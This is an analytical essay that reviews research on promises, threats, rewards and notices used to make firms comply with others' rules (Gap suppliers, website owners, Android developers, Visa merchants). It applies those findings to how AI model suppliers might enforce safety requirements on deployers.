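Like a deployer, a dealer is an independent firm that builds its business around another company's product, serves the final customers itself, and does much of its work where the manufacturer can't watch. But a dealer usually sells the product unchanged, and it can't copy the product the way someone who downloads a model's weights can. Manufacturers also mostly ask dealers for things that increase sales, such as better shelf space, while a safety requirement may reduce sales for both the developer and the deployer.

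Marketing researchers usually sort a manufacturer's attempts at influence into six strategies. Suppose a supplier wants the company behind the tutoring app to add a filter for messages about self-harm.

- Information exchange: the supplier discusses how such products handle distressed pupils, without asking for anything in particular.
- Recommendation: it advises the company that a filter would be good for its business.
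- Request: it asks for the filter and gives no reason.
- Promise: it offers a discount if the company adds the filter.
- Threat: it says it will suspend the account if the company doesn't.
- Legal plea: it points to the clause in the contract that requires a filter.

Many of these researchers class promises as coercive, along with threats, presumably because both attach a consequence to the other firm's decision. When they conclude that non-coercive strategies work better, they mean that arguments and advice work better than either promises or threats. A reader who takes "coercive" in its everyday sense would misread this conclusion as favouring inducements.

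Other researchers classify rewards as non-coercive. Le, Cheng and Tran (2018), in *The Exercise of Power Sources in Distribution Channels*, pooled studies from 1974 to 2014 and found that rewards tended to be used with expertise and information, and coercion with appeals to legitimate authority. This doesn't show that methods used together have the same effect on a dealer. Leonidou, Aykol and colleagues even use both labels in one paper, *Drivers and outcomes of exercised power in buyer-seller relationships*, listing reward as a form of coercive power in the abstract and as non-coercive in the conclusion.

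### Promises and threats worked only on dependent firms

The most relevant study of compliance is *Decomposing Influence Strategies* (2005). Payan and McFarland predicted that a dealer would comply more when the manufacturer gave it a fuller argument, and they added a seventh strategy, "rationality", in which the argument is complete. A supplier using this strategy might explain how often pupils mention self-harm, how many of those messages a filter catches and what the filter costs before asking the deployer to use it.

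Payan and McFarland's results mostly matched their prediction. Fuller arguments were associated with more compliance, while promises and threats produced compliance only from firms that depended heavily on the other party. The exception was recommendations, which reduced compliance. Payan and McFarland later found that this happened where trust was low. An explanation found afterwards is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, but this one makes sense, since a firm that distrusts its supplier may suspect that the advice mainly benefits the supplier.

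The compliance condition, in which a supplier can't hurt a deployer by more than the cost of switching, fits the result for threats but not the result for promises. An $8,000 discount should be worth $8,000 to any customer that stays, however easily it could leave. One possible reason for the mismatch is that manufacturers can offer more to dealers that buy more from them. If a dealer buys $1 million of goods a year, a 5 per cent discount saves it $40,000 when one manufacturer supplies 80 per cent of those goods, but only $1,000 when that manufacturer supplies 2 per cent. If something similar holds for AI, an ordinary discount may not persuade the deployers that threats can't, because a firm that spends little on a model would save little from a lower price.

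Leonidou and colleagues cite studies of compliance from 1976 and 1987, so Payan and McFarland somewhat overstated the gap when they said earlier research had not examined it. In their short review, Leonidou and colleagues conclude that non-coercive methods generally make compliance more likely than coercive ones, and that threats work better when the target fears the punishment and believes the sender would impose it. But these researchers use "compliance" broadly enough to include a change of attitude or closer coordination, so a deployer could count as compliant if it changed its attitude to human review without hiring a reviewer.

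Leonidou and colleagues also found in their pooled data that firms used rewards more with dependent partners and threats slightly more with partners that depended on them less. Together with Payan and McFarland's result, this suggests that firms often make threats where threats are least likely to work. If so, a survey that ignores dependence would understate how effective threats can be, though not by much, because the tendency is weak.

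### What threats do to the relationship

Most of this research measures how the dealer feels about the manufacturer. Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar (1999), in *A meta-analysis of satisfaction in marketing channel relationships*, counted 71 studies of satisfaction between 1970 and 1996, more than for any other outcome. They distinguish economic satisfaction, with sales and margins, from noneconomic satisfaction, with how respectful and easy to work with the partner is. Conflict is tension that arises when one firm thinks another is blocking its goals, and trust is the belief that the other firm is honest or means well.

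All of these can vary independently of compliance. The tutoring company might resent the filter but install it to keep its account, or it might like the supplier but never get around to installing the filter.

Leonidou and colleagues estimated how six methods affect conflict and satisfaction, using 44 sets of data published between 1972 and 2013. Each figure below is a standardised path coefficient, which is the change in conflict or satisfaction, in standard deviations, when a firm's use of one method rises by one standard deviation and its use of the others stays the same.

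| Method | Conflict | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.33 | +0.48 |
| Threat or punishment | +0.66 | −0.56 |
| Expertise | −0.24 | +0.42 |
| Information | −0.23 | +0.18 |
| Being a partner others identify with | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.24 |
| Appeal to contract or law | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |

Rewards and threats have clearly opposite effects, and the link between threats and conflict is the strongest in the table. The figures for appeals to contract or law may be more useful to a supplier. Leonidou and colleagues conclude that such appeals damage relationships, but their estimates of the effect are close to zero. Reminding a deployer of a clause it has accepted may therefore cause much less trouble than threatening to suspend the deployer, at least if the deployer considers the clause fair. The analysis comes from a work-in-progress paper, so the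 exact coefficients deserve some caution.

A later review, *A meta-analytic review of influence strategies in marketing channel relationships* (Johnston, Le and Cheng, 2018), supports the general pattern. It found that non-coercive strategies improve the quality of a partnership and coercive ones harm it. The size of both effects depends on how much the partner values the benefit or minds the damage, what it expected, and how much pressure it will tolerate. Johnston and colleagues conclude that a firm choosing a strategy has to trade one goal against another. The review also measures partnership quality, so a supplier that cares only about whether deployers keep their filters on can't tell from it which strategy works better.

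Relationships could still affect compliance later. In a companion study, *The Effects of Influence Strategies and Dependence on Satisfaction*, Payan and McFarland found that influence strategies affected satisfaction only through trust. If threats lower trust, and recommendations backfire when trust is low, a supplier that threatens a deployer this year may make its own safety advice counterproductive next year. Nobody seems to have followed the same firms for long enough to check this. Such an effect would matter most for requirements that suppliers can't monitor, because they have to rely mostly on the deployer's goodwill.

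The pattern also appears in poorer countries. *Economic and Social Satisfaction in Marketing Channels*, a study set in an African country, found that threats lowered both economic and social satisfaction. Promises raised economic satisfaction and, contrary to the theory under test, did not undermine the firms' autonomy. In *Influence tactics and marketing channel relationship management*, Dang-Van, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed purchase managers at 559 Vietnamese firms and found that rational tactics helped firms share knowledge and manage conflict, while coercive tactics hindered both.

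Most surveys of this kind cover each firm only once, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Threats may cause conflict, but a manufacturer is also more likely to threaten a dealer it is already fighting with. Dang-Van and colleagues collected their data in three rounds, which helps establish what came first. But a quarrel that began before the first round could still explain both the threats in one round and the bad relations in the next.

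### Who makes threats in a simulated market

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by creating the market themselves. Gundlach and Cadotte's *Exchange Interdependence and Interfirm Interaction* used a simulated market to study how much pairs of trading partners depended on each other in total, and how unequal that dependence was. Gundlach's earlier doctoral dissertation, *Interorganizational influence processes in market channels*, also used a simulated market to examine influence, including how a partner perceived the other side's strategies.

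When both sides depended heavily on each other, they used fewer coercive strategies and more non-coercive ones, had less conflict left over, and rated each other's performance more highly. The stronger side of an unequal pair made more demands and more statements about what the other side ought to do. It did not threaten or punish more, although Gundlach and Cadotte had also expected it to.

That second result probably applies better to most AI deployers, because a small firm that builds on an API needs the supplier far more than the supplier needs it. A powerful supplier may not have to make explicit threats, since its customers already know it can close their accounts. When OpenAI told Daybreak users to adopt hardware security keys, for example, a simple instruction was probably enough. A researcher who counted only explicit threats would underestimate how much compliance came from fear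 of losing access. But the simulation recorded which strategies people chose without showing whether they worked, and participants had much less at stake than people running real businesses.

### What companies say about rewarding their vendors

Practitioners at 334 companies in 17 industries answered a survey about getting their vendors to stop breaking social and environmental rules, which are much closer to a safety requirement. Depending on the type, both penalties and incentives could be associated with fewer violations and lower operating costs for the buyer. Two incentives, training and more business, were strongly associated with both outcomes.

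This is encouraging for inducements, but the data are opinions, typically from one person who both describes what the company offers its vendors and judges how well they behave. Someone who helped set up a training programme has a reason to think it worked, and an optimist may answer both questions favourably. Respondents also know only about violations that somebody found. A vendor with a valuable contract to protect might hide its violations better, and the buyer would count this as an improvement.

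Reverse causation is a separate problem, and more accurate measurement alone wouldn't remove it. Suppose a buyer has 100 vendors, and 50 of them improve for reasons unrelated to the buyer, such as a new owner. The buyer then gives more business to 40 of the vendors that improved and 10 of those that didn't. Among the vendors that got more business, 80 per cent improved, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The extra business seems to quadruple the rate of improvement, even though it came after the improvement and had no effect on it.

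Researchers can deal with the first problem by using audit records, as they have in studies of factories supplying Gap Inc. To deal with the second as well, they need to know what happened to similar vendors that didn't get the reward.

The results apply only partly to AI deployers. A clothing company can reward a factory with larger orders, but an AI supplier sells to its deployers rather than buying from them. The nearest equivalent might be to send them customers, for example by giving compliant products a better position in an app store. Training carries over more easily but, like a free content filter, it makes compliance cheaper rather than rewarding it.

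### Rewards and punishments in cooperation games

Laboratory experiments are much better than surveys at establishing cause and effect, because the researcher decides who faces a reward or a punishment. Many use a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate.

Suppose four players get $10 each and can put any amount into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all four put in everything, each ends up with $20. If one keeps her $10 while the others put in all of theirs, she ends up with $25 and they get $15 each. In a common version with punishment, players then see what the others put in and can pay to reduce someone's earnings, often by $3 for every $1 they spend. In other versions, the experimenter fines the least cooperative player or gives a bonus to cooperative ones.

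Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 187 results from experiments of this kind with adults. They measured each effect as d, the difference in average cooperation between players with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.51 for rewards (33 results) and 0.70 for punishments (154 results). If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random player who faces punishment cooperates more than a random player without any incentive about 69 per cent of the time. The figure is about 64 per cent for rewards, and it would be 50 per cent if incentives had no effect.

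The difference between 0.51 and 0.70 was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so chance could explain it. But the published margins of error are compatible with anything from a very slight advantage for rewards to an advantage of about 0.4 for punishments, so the result doesn't show that the two work equally well. The evidence leans modestly towards punishments, and it isn't clearer mainly because there were few reward experiments.

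Both effects varied a great deal between settings.

| Setting | Punishment (d) | Reward (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays to use it | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Free to use | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Central authority applies it | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Other players apply it | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Game played once | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Game repeated | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Players earn real money | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Payoffs are hypothetical | 0.31 | 0.23 |

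An AI supplier is more like a central authority than a fellow player. Punishments and rewards from central authorities had almost the same effect size, 0.55 and 0.50 respectively. Punishment by other players had a larger effect, but players usually had to pay to punish one another, while experimenters mostly imposed fines for free. The advantage disappeared once Balliet and colleagues accounted for this difference.

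Both rewards and punishments worked better when the sender had to pay for them. Balliet and colleagues suggest that people take the expense as a sign that the sender cares about the group and isn't just pursuing its own interests. A deployer might likewise take a supplier's rule more seriously if the supplier gives up revenue to enforce it, and less seriously if the rule also protects the supplier from competitors. The effect of 0.97 for costly rewards is uncertain, though, because it rests on only eight results, and two experiments by McCusker and Carnevale, with effects of 2.17 and 1.88, raise it considerably.

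Repetition mattered more than the choice between reward and punishment. In a single round, rewards had no statistically significant effect and punishments had a small one. Over repeated rounds, both had large effects, and punishment worked best when players stayed in the same group. Both methods are therefore more likely to work on a customer that pays for an API every month, and so deals with the supplier repeatedly, than on someone who downloads a model once and never contacts the supplier again.

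Results also differed between countries. Punishment had an average effect of 1.27 in Australian studies and no effect in Russian ones. Rewards had a much larger effect in the United States (0.88) than in the Netherlands (0.16), but the Dutch reward studies all used a single round and most of the American ones used several, so this gap may have little to do with nationality.

The effects behind these averages varied between studies. If they follow a bell curve, punishment would fail to increase cooperation, or would reduce it, in roughly one setting in ten, and rewards would do so in slightly more than one in ten. Unpublished failures don't seem to have inflated the averages. When Balliet and colleagues tested for missing studies, the ones that appeared to be missing had large effects, and adjusting for them raised the estimates to 0.64 for rewards and 0.81 for punishments.

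The games differ from AI deployment in ways that probably make punishment more effective in the games. Players usually can't leave, whereas a deployer can switch to another supplier or download a model. Players can often see exactly what everyone contributed, while a supplier can't see whether a hospital reviews a chatbot's advice. Cooperation in the games also benefits the other players, so a punished player can see whom she has let down. Deployers mostly impose risks on their users and the public, who aren't party to the contract. Balliet and colleagues also measured only the increase in cooperation, not the cost of monitoring and incentives, which a supplier would have to pay.

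### Why money does so little in field experiments

Rewards look much weaker in another large body of experiments. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies of whether paying people makes them perform better. The studies covered school grades, charitable acts such as giving blood, games and paid work. About three-quarters of the estimates came from field experiments, which study people doing fairly ordinary activities outside a laboratory.

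The average partial correlation between payment and performance was 0.046, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even this was probably too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Cala and colleagues found that small studies reported larger effects than big ones. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so those that found weaker effects were probably less likely to be published. One of the methods they used implied that significant positive estimates were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

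After correction, the average correlation was around 0.02 under most of their methods. When they also allowed for differences between the studies, the effect was about 0.07 in laboratory experiments and close to zero in field experiments. If half the people in an experiment received the payment, a correlation of 0.02 would correspond to a d of about 0.04, compared with 0.51 for rewards in the cooperation games.

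Part of this gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. A player in a cooperation game only has to choose a larger number to cooperate more, while a pupil offered $50 for a better mark has to study, and may not know how to study well. Cala and colleagues also mention that the reward may distract people, that the studies may measure performance badly, and that payment may weaken people's own reasons for doing the task, an effect called crowding out.

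Some safety requirements, such as switching on a content filter, are a matter of choice, so the cooperation games are probably the better guide to whether a discount would work. Others, such as making a chatbot behave safely through long conversations with distressed teenagers, take skill, and a firm that lacks it may fail however large the reward. For these, paying for training and tests may achieve more than paying for results.

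The field experiments are still fairly different from the case of AI deployers. Only 147 of the estimates concern paid work, most subjects were students, and none of the four kinds of performance is compliance with a safety rule. A company with an accounts department may also respond to a discount more predictably than a teenager responds to a prize. But the results count against assuming that a larger reward always has a larger effect. Before any correction, the average effect was 0.038 for larger payments and 0.056 for smaller ones.

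Cala and colleagues also compared incentives presented as gains with incentives presented as losses. The averages before correction were 0.048 and 0.040, respectively, so there is no sign that the prospect of losing money motivated people more. This is relevant to whether a supplier should pay deployers after an audit or give them a discount first and take it back for violations. It is a poor guide to threats to cut off access, because a student who loses a bonus is usually no worse off than before the experiment, while a deployer that loses its model may have nothing left to sell.

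## Field studies of firms under pressure to comply

For years the American clothing company Gap Inc. gave extra help to factories that failed its labour inspections. In 2016 it kept the help and added a threat to stop buying from them. Researchers later obtained the inspection records, which cover real firms with their own money at stake, unlike laboratory experiments or surveys of managers. Other studies cover similar pressure on website owners, app developers and shops that take payment cards. None of these studies concerns AI deployers, but all these firms had to decide whether to follow someone else's rule.

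### What happened when Gap added a threat

Gap buys from the factories, whereas an AI supplier sells to deployers. The comparison is still relevant because Gap, like an AI supplier, sets the requirements and can end the relationship.

*Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025) analyses inspections from 2010 to 2019. The earlier draft, *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (2020), covers 1,366 factories in 33 countries and gives most of the detail.

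Inspectors visited each factory about once a year, for a day or two. They checked fire exits and payroll records, interviewed 5 to 50 workers, and looked for more than 700 kinds of violation. Each factory started with a full score and lost points for every violation, and more for serious or repeated ones. A computer calculated the score after the inspectors left, and any factory below a fixed mark failed.

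Until mid-2016, Gap monitored a failing factory more closely and gave it more help with a plan to fix its violations. It rarely dropped a factory for failing. From mid-2016, the managers who place Gap's orders also contacted the factory and told it to pass in future or risk losing Gap's business. A factory usually got at least one more chance. Distelhorst reports in *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations — but consequences can* that Gap did carry out the threat, ending business with more than 40 per cent of the factories that failed twice in a row in 2017 and 2018.

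Amengual and Distelhorst compared factories just below the pass mark with factories just above it, rather than all failing factories with all passing ones, because factories that fail are probably worse run. A factory one point short may differ from one that barely passed only because boxes were blocking an exit that day. If later scores jump at the pass mark, the likely cause is the failing grade and whatever Gap did in response. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, would be unreliable if factories could aim for a score just above the mark, but the scores did not bunch there.

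| Inspections | Response to a failing grade | Effect on the next score, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Support | −1.2 (−4.0 to 1.6) |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | Support | −2.2 (−19.6 to 15.1) |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 | Support and threat | +11.6 (2.8 to 20.4) |
| Mid-2016 to 2019, factories with under 6 years as Gap suppliers | Support and threat | +3.8 (−10.8 to 18.4) |
| Mid-2016 to 2019, factories with 6 years or more | Support and threat | +25.9 (9.6 to 42.3) |

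A failing grade had practically no effect on a factory's next inspection with support alone, but once the threat was added, a failing grade raised the next score by 0.8 standard deviations and the chance of passing by 22 percentage points. In a simple count under the scoring system that Gap adopted in 2015, the share of failing factories that passed their next inspection rose from 64 per cent before the threat to 85 per cent afterwards.

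The finding about support is less certain than it looks, because Gap changed its scoring system a year before it introduced the threat. The estimate for 2010 to 2014 is precise but based on the old system. The estimate for 2015 to mid-2016 is based on the new one, and its margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the 11.6 points found later. Most definitions of violations stayed the same, so combining the two periods is reasonable, but the contrast with the later result depends heavily on the older data.

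Gap's own inspectors might also have gone easier on factories that had received a threat. To check this, Amengual and Distelhorst looked at inspections by Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's International Finance Corporation, whose inspectors generally didn't know the details of Gap's ratings. These inspections also showed no effect before the threat and a large effect afterwards, of about 29 points. That estimate comes from only 38 inspections, so it is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

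Factories that narrowly failed an inspection were no more likely to leave Gap's supply chain before the next one than factories that narrowly passed. This matters because dropping the worst factories would raise the average score even if no factory improved. Gap began to reinspect some failing factories after about six months instead of a year. Leaving out these early inspections gave similar results, though some estimates were no longer statistically significant.

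### Which factories responded

The threat worked mainly on factories that had sold to Gap for six years or more. The estimated effect on newer suppliers was small and could easily have been zero. Amengual and Distelhorst suggest that this is because older relationships are worth more to a factory and are harder to replace. Gap often bought over a third of a factory's estimated output, so losing its orders would have hurt. Their explanation is consistent with a general limit on threats to end a business relationship, which work only to the extent that the threatened firm depends on that relationship.

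When Gap offered only support between 2010 and 2014, factories failed to respond whether their relationship with Gap was longer or shorter than the typical 4.5 years. This counts against the idea that trust built over years makes cooperation sufficient on its own, at least for this buyer.

The published article adds that factories improved more when they faced more competition in their product category, probably because Gap could easily replace such a factory, which made the threat more believable. For AI, the comparable measure is competition among deployers. If twenty tutoring apps use the same model, the supplier loses little by cutting off one of them. Competition among suppliers has the opposite effect, because the deployer can switch to another supplier.

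### Gap did not test a reward

The study compares support alone with support plus a threat, so it can't show whether a reward would have worked better or worse than the threat. The support made compliance cheaper, as a free content filter does for an AI deployer, but it wasn't an inducement. Factories received it because they had failed an inspection, and they didn't have to improve first.

Gap may also have been rewarding compliant factories with more orders. Gap Inc.'s *Purchasing Practices* describes a scorecard that includes compliance with the company's code and informs purchasing decisions. Amengual and Distelhorst didn't measure how factories responded to the prospect of more orders, which would have required a separate comparison.

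Evidence from other buyers suggests that factories can't count on such a reward. Distelhorst and Locke studied more than 2,000 manufacturers in 36 countries and, according to ScienceBlog, found that those that became compliant gained an average of $110,000 in orders. But Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2020), in *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, found that orders from another retailer did not rise when factories improved. Both studies look at what buyers did after factories improved. To test an inducement, researchers would need to promise some factories a fixed bonus for passing and compare them with similar factories that weren't promised one.

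The threat may have worked partly by changing who delivered the message. Before 2016, Gap's social responsibility staff told factories about labour standards, while a separate department placed the orders. The first version of the study, *Can sourcing help enforce global labor standards?* (2019), describes the change as aligning the two departments. A factory manager who had treated the code as a formality could now see that the people who paid for the clothes cared about it. An AI supplier has a similar problem if its safety team sends a customer warnings while its sales team offers the same customer a larger contract.

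New managers had also taken over the programme, several years after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh, killing more than a thousand people. Other things could therefore have changed along with the threat. Amengual and Distelhorst found similar results when they excluded the Bangladeshi factories, and they found no other major change in the consequences of a failing grade in their interviews with Gap's managers.

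Even with the threat, factories that failed an inspection averaged 16 violations at the next one, down from about 22. The most serious violations fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per factory. Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway, because a factory that fails after an unusually bad day tends to do better next time. Amengual and Distelhorst expect factories to stop improving once they pass, since the threat no longer applies to them. A supplier that threatens deployers over a minimum standard should expect many of them to do no more than meet it.

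### Warning website owners about a privacy fault

Gap could itself impose the loss it threatened, but someone with no power to punish can still warn a firm about a loss that others might impose. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) tested how well such warnings work in a randomised trial in Germany. The trial covered 4,754 websites that used Google Analytics, a visitor-tracking tool, without the setting that shortens each visitor's IP address before Google stores it. A German court had ruled that omitting this setting broke data protection law.

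The researchers randomly assigned the owners to receive a message or nothing. Some messages explained only that the fault harmed visitors' privacy. Others also cited the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and a third kind also warned of fines of up to 4 per cent of annual turnover. The messages came from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group, by email or by letter. Every message mentioned a free online tool that checked whether a site had the fault.

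| Message | Still faulty just before the reminder | Still faulty at the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| Privacy | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| Privacy law | 56.6% | 41.9% |
| Privacy law and fines | 50.1% | 33.7% |

The figures in the middle column, which describe the sites 26 to 35 days after the first message, are more reliable than the final figures because they predate the reminders sent to owners who hadn't fixed the fault. The researchers accidentally mentioned fines in every reminder letter from the law group, including letters to owners who should have received a milder version.

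A plain message about privacy reduced the share of faulty sites by 23 percentage points, more than half of the total reduction. Citing the law reduced it by another 13 points, and mentioning fines by 6.5 more. Ignorance was probably a large part of the problem. In a survey after the trial, only 13 per cent of the owners who answered had known that their site lacked the setting, and about a fifth hadn't known that it used Google Analytics at all.

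This strengthens the case for giving a test, rather than an incentive, to AI deployers that have weakened a model's safeguards by accident. In Germany, it also helped that the fix was cheap. Owners had to change a setting or remove a tool that some of them never used, and 36 per cent of those who complied removed it. A letter might have less effect on a company asked to hire people to review a chatbot's medical advice, because that would cost much more.

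### Who sends the warning, and how owners reacted

Before the reminder, 55.0 per cent of sites contacted by the law group were still faulty, compared with 59.9 per cent for the private citizen and 61.4 per cent for the computer scientists. Only the difference between the two university groups was statistically significant. Letters worked better than emails, with 55.6 per cent of sites still faulty compared with 66.3 per cent, though spam filters may explain some of that difference. Across combinations of sender, medium and message, the share still faulty ranged from 39.4 per cent for letters from the law group that mentioned fines to 82.0 per cent for emails about privacy from the computer scientists.

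None of the senders could impose a fine, so the trial tested warnings rather than threats, though some owners may have taken them as threats. German competition law lets a firm's competitors send a formal demand that the recipient has to pay for, and some people have misused this. In the survey, owners rated the private citizen as the least trustworthy sender, yet owners who heard from the private citizen fixed their sites about as often as those who heard from the computer scientists. Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients may have feared a lawsuit. Customers could also mistake an AI supplier's warning about the law for a threat, especially since the supplier can close their accounts.

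Few owners objected openly. Of the 764 who contacted the researchers, 260 thanked them, 204 asked for help and 19 complained. Some of the 19 threatened legal action or sent a bill for their time. Most survey respondents found the message trustworthy and 88 per cent wanted similar notices in future, but people who distrusted the message were less likely to answer a survey from the same researchers. Among 252 owners who explained why they were suspicious, 64 said the message looked like a threat, spam or an advertisement.

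The mistake with the reminders created a small, unplanned test of raising the pressure later. Among owners who had first received a letter from the law group about privacy alone and hadn't acted, 70 per cent still had the fault 24 days after a reminder that mentioned fines. The figure was 55 per cent among those whose first letter had mentioned fines. Some owners may have recognised the letterhead and not read the second letter closely. The comparison has no proper control group, but it suggests that the first message should mention any serious consequence.

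Seven months after the study ended, only 3.5 per cent of the sites that had become compliant had the fault again. Compliance may not last as well for human review, which staff have to repeat every day, whereas a setting tends to stay as the owner left it.

### Google Play's notices and deadlines

Google Play, the main Android app store, has used both notices and threats to get developers to fix security flaws in their apps. Google scans each app before accepting it and keeps scanning it afterwards. If it finds a known flaw, it tells the developer and links to instructions for fixing it. Once the developer uploads a new version that fixes the flaw, the alert disappears within a few hours.

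Google's App Security Improvement programme began in 2014 with two campaigns that notified developers about passwords and keys left inside their apps but set no deadlines. Google started setting deadlines in 2015. Developers who miss one may be unable to publish updates to the app until they fix the flaw. This is a threat in the sense used here, because Google controls the loss and the developers could previously publish updates. It is fairly mild, since the existing version can stay on sale.

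Google has continued to send some notices without deadlines. Its published list contains 26 campaigns with a deadline and 12 without one. Of the five most recent campaigns, which began between September 2019 and February 2022, four have no deadline.

Technology Decisions' *Google's ASI program has helped secure 275,000 apps* reported that more than 90,000 developers had fixed 275,000 apps, up from 100,000 apps the previous April. Google's current total is over a million. These figures show that a platform can get a very large and scattered group of firms to make technical repairs, but not how much the deadlines contributed. Google kept expanding the list of flaws it scanned for, so the total would have risen even if developers had responded exactly as before.

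The total also isn't given as a share of the apps that Google flagged, so a million repaired apps could be 95 per cent of them or half. Some developers may have removed an app instead of fixing it, and others may have fixed a flaw unknowingly by updating a piece of software that contained it. Comparing campaigns with and without deadlines wouldn't isolate the effect of the deadlines either, because Google presumably sets them for the more serious flaws, which developers also have more reason to fix.

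Google could test this by giving a random half of the affected developers a deadline and the other half only a notice. Until it publishes such a test, the programme is better evidence for automatic detection and clear instructions than for threats. Blocking updates also puts no pressure on developers who have abandoned an app, because they don't plan to update it. Deployers that have stopped maintaining a finished product may be just as hard to influence.

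### Comparing a developer with its competitors

Google also tried a method with no deadline. Android apps must ask for permission to use things like a phone's location or contacts, and some ask for more than they need. Google can't easily tell which requests are unnecessary. A torch app probably doesn't need the user's contacts, but its developer may have a reason Google doesn't know about.

*Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes a warning that avoids this problem by using a comparison with similar apps. Developers see it when their app requests a permission that hardly any apps with a similar function request. Of the apps that received a warning, 59 per cent dropped permissions, across different kinds of app and levels of popularity.

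The alert was persuasion rather than an inducement or a threat, since Google attached no consequence to ignoring it. The 59 per cent doesn't show how many developers would have dropped the permission without the alert. Some may also have suspected that Google would act later, because it decides which apps stay in its shop. Still, this is an encouraging response to a message that costs almost nothing to send.

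An AI supplier could do the same by telling the maker of the tutoring app that most similar products send user identifiers and that its app doesn't. The method works only when most firms already comply. If nine in ten hospital chatbots lacked human review, an honest comparison would reassure the makers of those nine that they were doing nothing unusual.

### Visa pays early compliers and fines late ones

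Visa used both a reward and fines to try to improve card security in American shops. The card companies had agreed on a standard that, among other things, forbids shops to store certain card data after a sale, but most large shops hadn't shown that they met it. In December 2006 Visa offered $20 million in payments for compliance by the end of August 2007, and announced fines of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large shop that missed a later deadline.

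Visa paid and fined the banks that process shops' card payments, because it has no direct contract with most shops. The banks could pass the fines on to the shops. Visa also made compliance a condition of some of its lowest transaction fees. This was a threat to shops that already benefited from those fees, because they could lose them, as with the withdrawn discount for identity checks.

| Visa transactions a year | Compliant in late 2006 | Compliant at the end of 2007 |
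|---|---|---|
| More than 6 million | About 36% | About 77% |
| 1 million to 6 million | About 15% | About 62% |

Visa reported that compliance more than doubled among the largest merchants in about a year and roughly quadrupled among the next group. This rapid improvement among firms that had been slow to act coincided with a package of rewards and fines, but we can't tell from the programme which part of the package mattered. Monthly figures would help only a little, because a merchant trying to avoid the September fine might finish in August and also earn its bank the reward.

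The amounts suggest that the fines mattered more. If the $20 million had been divided equally across 1,000 merchants, each merchant's bank would have received $20,000 for it. A merchant that stayed non-compliant for a year could have cost its bank up to $300,000. A large retailer might spend far more than either sum on replacing old tills and software, so a third possibility is that the deadline itself mattered most, because it gave security staff a date to cite to their managers.

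Events outside the programme also made merchants more careful. In January 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed that hackers had stolen data from what turned out to be tens of millions of cards. Other merchants could see that such a theft led to lawsuits and bad publicity. Many had also begun their security work before Visa announced the programme. Visa had no comparison group of similar merchants without the payments and fines, so nobody can separate the programme's effect from these other causes.

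The figures are for merchants that had validated their compliance, which is not quite the same as being secure. The largest merchants needed a yearly on-site assessment, while those in the next group could mostly complete a self-assessment questionnaire and have their networks scanned. In March 2008 the supermarket chain Hannaford disclosed the theft of about 4 million card numbers and said that it had met the standard. An AI deployer could likewise be certified without being safe, particularly if the certificate relies on what the deployer reports.

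### How close these firms are to AI deployers

The settings of these studies differ from AI deployment in how much the enforcer can observe, what the firm stands to lose, and how easily the firm can go elsewhere.

| Firm | What the enforcer can observe | What the firm could lose | Cost of going elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap factory | Working conditions and records, about once a year | A customer that often buys over a third of its output | High for long-standing factories |
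| German website | The fault, from outside, at any time | A fine or lawsuit from a third party | Low for the tool, but the law still applies |
| Android app | The app's code, at every upload and afterwards | The ability to publish updates | High, since few shops reach as many Android users |
| Large American shop | Assessors' reports and questionnaires | Fines that its bank passes on, and low fees | Very high, since customers expect to pay by Visa |
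| API customer | Requests to the model, but not the rest of the product | Access to the model | Varies with how much it has built around the model |
| User of downloaded weights | Only what it publishes | Support and future models | Close to zero for the copy it has |

The largest difference is how easily compliance can be observed. Google and the German researchers could detect a fault automatically and check whether the firm had fixed it. An AI supplier can do this for requests that reach its servers, so those results apply best to banned uses, missing user identifiers and other violations that appear in traffic. Human review is harder to observe, like overtime in a garment factory, which Gap discovered by reading payslips and talking to workers. AI suppliers rarely visit their customers, so a supplier that copied Gap's threat would also need to add inspections to copy the whole method.

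Dependence varies much more among AI deployers than among the firms in these studies. A start-up whose only product runs on one model may depend on its supplier more than any factory depended on Gap. A bank that tests several models side by side may hardly depend on any of them, and is more like the newer factories, on which the threat had no clear effect. The six-year dividing line doesn't apply to deployers, since OpenAI opened its first API only in 2020 and a software company can build its whole business around a model within months. Dependence is better judged by what a deployer would lose by leaving its supplier than by how long it has been a customer.

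Switching also has different consequences for safety. A shop that dropped Visa would probably still have accepted other cards under the same security standard, and a website owner who removed Google Analytics also removed the fault. But an AI deployer that leaves a strict supplier may keep the same unsafe product running on another model, as Project December did. Similarly, Gap ended its business with many of the factories that kept failing, and because its inspection records stop when a factory leaves, the study doesn't show whether their workers were better off afterwards.

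## Whether rewards still work better when deployers value their autonomy

Gap's factories seem to have improved because they couldn't easily replace Gap's orders. Some deployers may react differently to the same pressure. A founder who turned down investors to keep control of her company might refuse a supplier's demand even though she would have accepted it as advice, or she might do exactly what it required and nothing more.

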